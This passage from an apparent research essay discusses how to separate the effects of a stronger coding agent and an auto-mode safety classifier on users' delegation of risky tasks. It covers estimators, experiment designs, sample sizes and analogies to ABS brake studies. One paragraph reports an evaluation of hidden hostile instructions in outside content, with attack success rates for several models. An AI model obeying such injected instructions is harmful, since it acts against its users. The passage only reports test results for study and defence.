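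The old model also has to be rerun without user help, because users corrected it and gave it hints in the original sessions. Comparing those sessions with unaided runs of the new model would unfairly favor the old model. Running each model with and without the safeguard would also show whether the safeguard changes how often the model succeeds on the same tasks.

The measured improvement depends on which tasks are used to compare the models. In the earlier example, the new model is 17.5 points better on the original mix. On the later mix, the old model would succeed 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50% of the time, so the new model's 72.5% is an improvement of 22.5 points. The original mix is the safer control because neither the new model nor the safeguard influenced it. But it may include few of the tasks that users had considered too risky to delegate, so the researcher could report both figures.

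Replays have practical limits. Many tasks need someone to answer the agent's questions, and the new model may have seen the finished code during training. A small sample also gives a poor estimate of the agent's success rate for one person. With 20 tasks and a success rate of 70%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points on either side.

It takes less work to score each model on broad categories of tasks and weight the scores by each user's earlier usage. For someone who used to delegate 75% easy tasks and 25% hard ones, the new model would score 87.5%, whatever she delegates now. Each category can include many users' tasks, so its score is much less noisy than one based on a single person's 20 tasks.

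When a safeguard and a new model are released together, controlling for the agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks can't separate their effects if that rate rises equally for all users. Even a perfectly measured rate would change only on the day the safeguard arrived. To separate the effects, the analyst needs users whose work benefits from the new model by different amounts.

### Tribbia's within-version estimator

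Tribbia (2026), a Google employee, proposes an estimator in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* based on the fact that a new model improves some kinds of work more than others. Two people on the same version therefore experience different quality if one mostly writes code and the other mostly writes fiction.

The quality that user i experiences in week t is

Q_it = Σ_c w_ic q_c,v(t)

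Here w_ic is the share of the user's earlier work in category c, and q_c,v(t) is the quality score in that category for the version in use that week. The weights stay frozen at their values from before the new version. Tribbia then subtracts the average for all users on that version:

Qᶜ_it = Q_it − Q̄_v(t)

This leaves only how far a user's experienced quality is above or below average. The regression for how active users are each week is

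log-odds of activity_it = s(Qᶜ_it) + V_v(t) + h(t) + u_i + X_iθ

The function s is a smooth curve for the effect of quality. V is a separate effect for each version, which absorbs anything that reached everyone at the same time, such as a marketing campaign. The function h is a smooth trend over the weeks, u_i is the user's usual level of activity, and X_i contains the subscription type and earlier engagement.

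Tribbia tested the estimator only on synthetic data. The simulation covered 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with versions released in weeks 1, 8 and 16 and a known effect of quality on activity. Tribbia then fitted the regression to a sample of 2,000 users.

| Method | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights and version effects | 86.7% |
| Current weights | 61.6% |
| No version effects | 62.9% |
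| Changes in each user's activity, with a linear model | 77.9% |
| User fixed effects, with a linear model | 69.0% |

Weights based on current usage work badly because users shift toward tasks the agent has become better at, so the quality measure includes their response to the improvement. The observed success rate has the same problem. Weights fixed from earlier usage avoid it, but they measure a person's usual work imperfectly. With three weeks of earlier usage instead of seven, the estimator recovered only 78.5% of the effect.

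Tribbia corrected for this error by dividing the estimate by the reliability of the weights, measured as the average correlation between users' earlier and later weights (0.861). The estimate was 0.876 after allowing for repeated observations of the same person. The corrected estimate was therefore 0.876 / 0.861 = 1.017 (95% interval 0.915 to 1.109), compared with a true value of 1.

The same correction made other estimates less accurate. For session duration, the true effect was 0.400 and the uncorrected estimate was 0.396, but the corrected estimate was 0.459. For the chance that a user leaves, the true effect was −0.600, and the correction moved the estimate from −0.817 to −0.949. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the outcome and the form of the regression.

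It could also mislead in a study of delegation. If users shift to harder work because the model has improved, their earlier and later weights will differ even if both are accurate. Tribbia recommends estimating reliability from two halves of the earlier period, which avoids this problem.

Recovering an effect from synthetic data shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real users. The main assumption is that users with different kinds of work would otherwise have similar trends in activity, after adjusting for their subscription and earlier engagement. If programmers' use of AI is growing faster than novelists' for reasons other than quality, the estimator could count the difference as an effect of quality.

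One check for such a problem is whether the next version's quality scores predict current activity, which they should not. In the simulation they did, but Tribbia explains that users' scores on consecutive versions had a correlation of 0.97, so the check could not distinguish the two versions' scores.

The estimator also relies heavily on lasting differences between users. In the simulation, the score for coding rose from 3.50 to 4.41 and the score for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. Experienced quality therefore rises from 3.36 to 4.28 for a user who spends 80% of her time on coding and 20% on writing, and from 2.93 to 3.90 for a user with the opposite mix. The estimator removes the rise they share, which leaves the gap between them, and that gap narrows only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38. Most of the evidence thus comes from comparing coders with writers, who may differ in many other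 ways.

### Adding a measure of exposure to the safeguard

If a company releases a safeguard to everyone together with a model, the version effect also includes the safeguard's average effect. To estimate the safeguard's effect separately, the analyst needs a measure of how much each user could benefit from it.

One candidate is the share of the user's earlier actions that the safeguard covers. For auto mode, this could be the share that used to trigger a permission prompt and would now go to the classifier. Let S_it be 0 before the release and equal to that earlier share afterwards. The regression for consequential delegation is then

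Y_it = α_i + γ_t + βQ_it + δS_it + ε_it

Q_it is the user's fixed-task success rate, with frozen weights, and the other terms mean the same as in the earlier regressions. The user effects make β depend on how much each person's success rate improved. No one has tested this extension, even on synthetic data.

The invented figures below show how it would work for four equally large groups.

| Rise in fixed-task success | Earlier actions covered | Rise in consequential share |
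|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 5 points |
| 20 points | 5% | 8 points |
| 10 points | 15% | 7 points |
| 20 points | 15% | 10 points |

With coverage held fixed, a rise in success that is 10 points larger is associated with 3 more points of consequential work, so β is 0.3. With the rise in success held fixed, 10 more points of coverage are associated with 2 more points of consequential work, so δ is 0.2. The average user's success rate rises by 15 points, and the safeguard covers 10% of her actions. The better model therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the average 7.5-point rise in consequential work, and the safeguard accounts for 2.

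The date effect absorbs the last point, which is common to everyone. That point could come from a price cut, or from a response to the model or the safeguard that doesn't depend on exposure, such as greater trust after reading the announcement. The split also assumes that the effects are proportional to exposure and don't interact. Testing for an interaction would require a term for the product of Q and S.

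The method fails if the same users gain most from both improvements. Suppose only the first and last groups in the table exist. They differ by 10 points of success, 10 points of coverage and 5 points of consequential work, so the data give a single equation:

10β + 10δ = 5

The true values satisfy it, but so do a model effect of 0.5 with no safeguard effect and a safeguard effect of 0.5 with no model effect.

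This overlap is plausible for coding agents. An engineer who runs servers issues many commands that the classifier reviews, and she also benefits most if the new model is especially good at long operations tasks. Someone who mostly edits documentation gains little from either the classifier or the new model. If the two exposures have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are about 2.3 times as large as with no correlation.

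Overlap can also lead the analyst to attribute part of the model effect to the safeguard. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the analyst measures coverage exactly, and random error reduces the reliability of the success measure to 0.861. With both exposures in standard deviations, the estimated model effect falls to about 69% of its true size, and about a quarter of the true model effect is added to the safeguard estimate.

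Coverage is an imperfect measure because people with many covered actions already do riskier work, and their delegation may have been growing faster than other people's before the release. The analyst can check for faster growth in data from earlier months. Coverage also combines protection with convenience, because the classifier checks each covered action and the action no longer interrupts the user. It doesn't measure what users believe the classifier catches, so the analyst can't use it to identify misplaced trust.

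An analyst should calculate the correlation between the two exposures before looking at any delegation results. The most useful users are those with high exposure to one change and low exposure to the other. For example, an engineer whose routine deployments already succeeded with the old model has high coverage but little to gain from the new one. A developer who works on difficult algorithms in local files has much to gain from the new model but few covered actions. With too few such users, the estimates will be too uncertain to separate the two causes.

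## Experiments that vary the model and the safeguard separately

Statistical controls on usage data fail when the same people gain most from the new model and from the safeguard. A company can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets each one. The clearest design has four groups: the old or the new model, each with or without the safeguard. Users in all four groups choose their own tasks, as usual.

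### Four groups formed by chance

Anthropic could run this experiment with Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, which both support auto mode on its own API. It would randomly assign each user a model and separately randomize whether the user's sessions start in auto mode or Manual mode. Everyone would use the same release of the harness and start on the same day.

Because assignment is random, each group should contain a similar mix of ambitious users, cautious firms and people who run servers. A price cut or a fault during the experiment would reach all four groups. The researcher could therefore compare the groups' averages directly, without assuming that their trends would otherwise have been parallel. All four cells of the earlier two-by-two table would have data, so the researcher could calculate the 3-point interaction by subtraction.

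In this experiment, the condition without the safeguard would use permission prompts, which are also a safeguard. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of replacing one form of review with another, not the effect of having a safeguard compared with having none.

Colleagues may need to be in the same group, because they share code and tell each other what the agent can do. Assigning whole teams solves this but makes the estimates less precise. If teams have ten members and the correlation between teammates' behavior is 0.1, the experiment needs 1.9 times as many users as individual assignment would for the same precision.

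### How many users the experiment needs

Let n be the number of users in each group, and let s² now be the variance of the outcome among users in a group. Each group's average then has variance s²/n. When we add or subtract independent averages, their variances add.

- The safeguard's effect on one model is the difference between two averages, so its variance is 2s²/n.
- The average safeguard effect is half the sum of its effects on the two models. Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variance is (1/4)(4s²/n) = s²/n.
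- The interaction is the difference between the safeguard's effects on the two models. It uses all four averages without halving, so its variance is 4s²/n.

The number of users needed to detect an effect is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average safeguard effect therefore takes four times as many users as detecting the average effect, and an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

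The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming that users' shares of consequential tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column gives the number of users needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Quantity | Variance | Size in the example | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average safeguard effect | s²/n | 3.5 points | About 260 |
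| Safeguard effect on the new model | 2s²/n | 5 points | About 250 |
| Safeguard effect on the old model | 2s²/n | 2 points | About 1,570 |
| Interaction | 4s²/n | 3 points | About 1,400 |

Data from the same users can also be used to estimate the average capability effect, as precisely as the average safeguard effect. Two separate experiments would need twice as many people in total to reach the same precision.

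Records from before the experiment can reduce the number of users needed. If users' earlier share of consequential tasks has a correlation of 0.7 with their later share, adjusting for the earlier share removes about half of the variance, which cuts the required number of users by about half. The earlier share is safe to adjust for, unlike the observed success rate, because neither the model nor the safeguard could have affected it.

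### The Munich taxi trial

In the 1980s, road safety researchers ran an experiment that varied only the protection. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes how the researchers randomly assigned a sample of Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. They were testing risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a level they accept. If the theory is right, better brakes don't change that level, so drivers who have them should take less care and cancel out the benefit.

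The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes. For example, drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and they overestimated how safe they were under certain conditions. Only the overestimation necessarily involves a mistaken belief, so the trial found signs of both ordinary risk compensation and misplaced trust.

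According to a second-hand account on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the cars were otherwise identical, and those with ABS crashed slightly more often over three years. Even if that is accurate, a small difference in crashes doesn't prove that drivers fully compensated for the better brakes. If each group had 300 accidents, for example, the equal counts would be compatible with ABS causing anything from about 15% fewer crashes to 17% more. The behavior data also came from later years than the accident data, so they can't show directly what caused the accidents. And taxi drivers, as professionals, may learn faster than other people what their brakes can do.

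American evidence points the other way. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio and used license plates to identify which had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to ABS in real-world driving. That conclusion is too strong, because ABS was not randomly assigned to drivers, and a speed gun can't detect the inattention reported in Munich.

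Research on ABS also shows why an experiment has to control what people know about a safeguard. In an American telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, many drivers did not know what ABS did or whether their own car had it. In a test-track study they cite, drivers with ABS accelerated faster and braked later than drivers with conventional brakes. But only the ABS group had been told about the system's benefits and given a chance to practice with it, so the difference could come from the brakes, the explanation or the practice.

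Understanding a safeguard better may also make it more useful. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found that drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes (ABS) reported fewer accidents if they knew more about the system. But even the best informed reported about as many accidents as drivers without ABS. More careful drivers may learn more about their cars, so this comparison doesn't show that knowing more about ABS prevented accidents.

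### What to hide and what to tell users

The company should hide the model's name, including in menus and in the credit line that Claude Code adds to its work, so that users don't respond to the model's reputation. They will still notice if the agent makes fewer mistakes, and their response to that is part of the capability effect. A company that wants to measure the effect of a public release, including the publicity, should show the name.

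Researchers can't hide the removal of permission prompts from users, but a fifth group could separate the effect of protection from the effect of convenience. Its members would still answer every prompt, and the classifier would also check the actions they approved. If they knew about this second check and delegated more than people with prompts alone, the reason would be the added protection, because both groups would be interrupted equally often.

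Measuring misplaced trust requires another random assignment, this time among people who have the safeguard. All of them would see the product's ordinary notice about it, and half would also see the agent's true error rate and the safeguard's true catch rate on work like theirs. The difference between the two halves directly estimates the net size of misplaced trust. The invented figures below are for the new model with the safeguard.

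| Belief before the experiment | Share of users | Change in consequential share when told the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimated the protection | 75% | −5 points |
| Underestimated the protection | 25% | +3 points |
| All users | 100% | −3 points |

The average change of 3 points understates how much trust was misplaced, because some users had been too cautious and delegated more once they knew the rates. To see both responses, the researcher has to ask everyone beforehand how many of 100 dangerous actions they expect the safeguard to stop. The question may make people more careful, so both halves should answer it.

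This test has two weaknesses. Users may ignore the figures, so the test could miss some misplaced trust. The company also has to know the true rates, and Anthropic's tests of auto mode have found different catch rates for different kinds of danger. Giving some users a false rate would change their beliefs more sharply, but it could lead them to put a real database at risk.

### How long to run it and what to record

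The experiment has to run longer than the adaptation lag. If a 3-point rise builds evenly over six weeks, a two-week experiment would measure an average rise of only 0.5 points. A twelve-week experiment could use the last six weeks for its main result and report the first six separately.

Users also need time to discover that they have trusted a safeguard too much. If one delegation in forty ends in harm, as in the earlier example, someone who delegates five consequential tasks a week would wait eight weeks on average for the first harmful mistake. A short experiment would mostly measure how much people trust the safeguard before they have seen it fail.

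Some participants will switch to a newer model during those twelve weeks. The researcher should keep them in their original groups and count their work on every model.

The main outcome should be the number of consequential tasks each user requests, along with their share of all her tasks, because the share alone can rise if she delegates fewer routine tasks. The grader should judge how much damage a mistake could do, based on the original request and without seeing the model or the permission mode. The highest possible loss among a user's delegated tasks is also worth recording, because it is the closest observable counterpart to L* in the delegation formula.

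Other records help explain a difference between groups. Completed harm, including harm to people outside the company, shows whether extra delegation outweighed the protection. Time spent checking the agent's work shows whether users relaxed their own supervision. The company should also ask what participants did by hand or with a competitor's agent, in case the experiment only moved risky work elsewhere. It should choose the main outcome and the measurement period before it sees any results.

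### Experiments that assign the model at random

Researchers can randomly assign models to people. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do a professional task with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Participants finished about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models.

But the quality of their work did not improve with better models. Merali had experts grade the models' unaided answers to analytical tasks on a scale of 0 to 7, and the grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute. The best models scored above 6. People working with AI scored about 4.3 on average, whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the weaker models' drafts and appear to have made the strongest models' answers worse.

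A better score on a fixed set of tasks may therefore not lead to better results for users, who respond to the results they get. The gap could have other causes, such as participants writing worse instructions than the researcher did. Merali also assigned the tasks, so the experiment did not measure what people would have chosen to delegate. Participants used chatbots with little access to tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

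*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) separated the direct effect of a better model from the effect of users adapting to it. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture with one of two OpenAI image models, DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, without knowing which one they had. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average and produced closer matches.

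The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the average gain in similarity to the target picture, compared with DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues credited about half of the 0.0164 gain to the model and half to users' adaptation. They counted the model first, and the order affects the split, as in the earlier two-by-two example, because most of the benefit of adaptation appeared only with the better model. If we count adaptation first, it accounts for only 0.0020, or about 12%, and the model accounts for the rest. The 0.0020 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

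A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the better model, often by adding details that the user did not want. A safeguard that users don't know about could also make a model work less well for them. No group used DALL-E 2 with rewriting, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting would have worsened the old model's results as much.

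Participants in this experiment changed how they worded a request, but they all had to reproduce a picture that the researchers had picked, and a bad image harmed nobody. To study how people delegate when mistakes have consequences, researchers would have to let participants decide which tasks to hand over and have them lose something if a task is done badly.

### Tests of safeguards without a choice of task

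Anthropic's study of paid testers compared two kinds of review on the same dangerous commands. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it was about how they responded to permission prompts.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode caught 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, six more than auto mode alone. These commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers did not own the system. People might add more on their own production systems, where they have information that the classifier lacks.

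The study measured how well people review an action, not which tasks they delegate. Anthropic could extend it by letting the testers choose among tasks and turning auto mode on for a random half of the testers. If that half chose riskier work than the others, the difference would be an effect of the safeguard, and the measured catch rates would help show whether the extra risk was justified.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in outside content could make agents take harmful actions. The evaluation tested several models in guarded and unguarded permission modes. With the newest Claude models, fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded even with permission checks off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI's model was more vulnerable, and Auto-review reduced the attackers' success rate by about two-thirds.

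The amount of harm a safeguard prevents therefore depends on the model it protects. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Anthropic paid for it and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before the results came out. The evaluation can help estimate the catch rate g for one kind of attack, but it involved no users, so it can't help estimate how delegation changes when people learn that the protection exists.

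### Objections to holding features back

A company that withholds a safeguard may expose people to harm it knows how to prevent. If auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than people do, assigning someone to permission prompts for twelve weeks is hard to defend. Some of the harm would also fall on people who never agreed to take part, such as the online shop's customers.

The strength of this objection depends on how participants handled permission checks before the experiment. For people who read every prompt carefully, neither manual review nor auto mode is clearly safer, but people who skip all permission checks have much more to gain from auto mode. The experiment should never leave anyone with less protection than they already have, and it should exclude accounts where a mistake could endanger someone's health.

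The company also needs a rule for stopping the experiment early. Severe errors are so rare that a statistical comparison would probably detect a difference too late. An independent reviewer should instead examine each serious incident as it happens and decide whether the experiment can continue.

Tribbia writes that many companies are unwilling to keep people on old models, because maintaining an old version costs money, users get inconsistent products, and some of them miss out on a better one. These problems are smaller while the company still sells the old model to other customers, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. A company could also give participants free usage to make up for the inconvenience.

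If no old model is available, the company could randomly vary the effort level on the new one, using lower effort to approximate a weaker agent. Lower effort also makes the agent faster, so this would measure users' response to both speed and quality. The company could also randomize only the safeguard on the new model. That experiment can't show how the safeguard's effect depends on the model, but it measures the effect that matters for deciding whether to keep the safeguard in the current product.

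Companies often release features gradually, so they could choose at random which accounts wait a short time. Auto mode became the default for Enterprise and API customers about six weeks later than for Pro, Max and Team users. If Anthropic had chosen at random which accounts within each plan would wait, the groups would have been comparable, and the average delay could have been just as long. Administrators who need time to review a change should be able to ask for a later date. Six weeks is only as long as the upper estimate of the adaptation lag, so the experiment could miss slower responses.

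In a random encouragement design, a company leaves the safeguard open to everyone and invites a random half of users to use it. Anthropic could have randomized its one-time offer to switch to auto mode in this way. Suppose the invitation raises the use of auto mode from 10% to 30% and the average share of consequential tasks by 0.4 percentage points. Dividing the second increase by the first, as for the change of default, gives an effect of 0.4 / 0.20 = 2 percentage points on the users who switched because of the invitation.

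The invitation should avoid claims about safety, which could make people bolder even if they decline the safeguard. The main drawback of this design is its low precision. If an invitation persuades only a fifth of users, the study needs 25 times as many people as an experiment in which everyone follows the assignment. A company could also randomly invite people to try the new model. But if each invitation independently persuades a fifth of users, only 4% would adopt both because of the invitations, so the interaction between the model and the safeguard would be almost impossible to measure.

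**Simulated consequences.** Researchers can also test how people respond to weak protection without putting real systems at risk. Suppose each participant runs a simulated shop, starts with $20, and chooses which database migrations to delegate to an agent. A success earns 20 cents, and an error that the safeguard misses costs between $1 and $20, depending on the migration. The researcher applies the result of one randomly chosen migration to the participant's $20, so nobody can lose more than that.

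Because the agent is simulated, the researcher can set its success rate at 90% or 95% and the safeguard's catch rate at 50% or 75%. With a benefit of 20 cents, the largest acceptable loss ranges from $3.60 to $15.20 across these four combinations, as calculated earlier.

Cautious people would stop below these limits even if they knew the rates. To measure misplaced trust, the researcher would randomly give half the participants the true rates and the other half only a general description of the safeguard. If the second half accepted larger losses, the difference would be due to their mistaken beliefs. The experiment doesn't require any company's cooperation, which matters because most of the existing data come from the companies that sell the agents.

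People who risk losing $15 in a simulation may take chances that they would avoid at work, where they could lose a customer database, so the size of the effect could be quite different in practice. A company could check this by running a short random delay with real users and comparing the results, starting with tasks where it can restore the data if something goes wrong.
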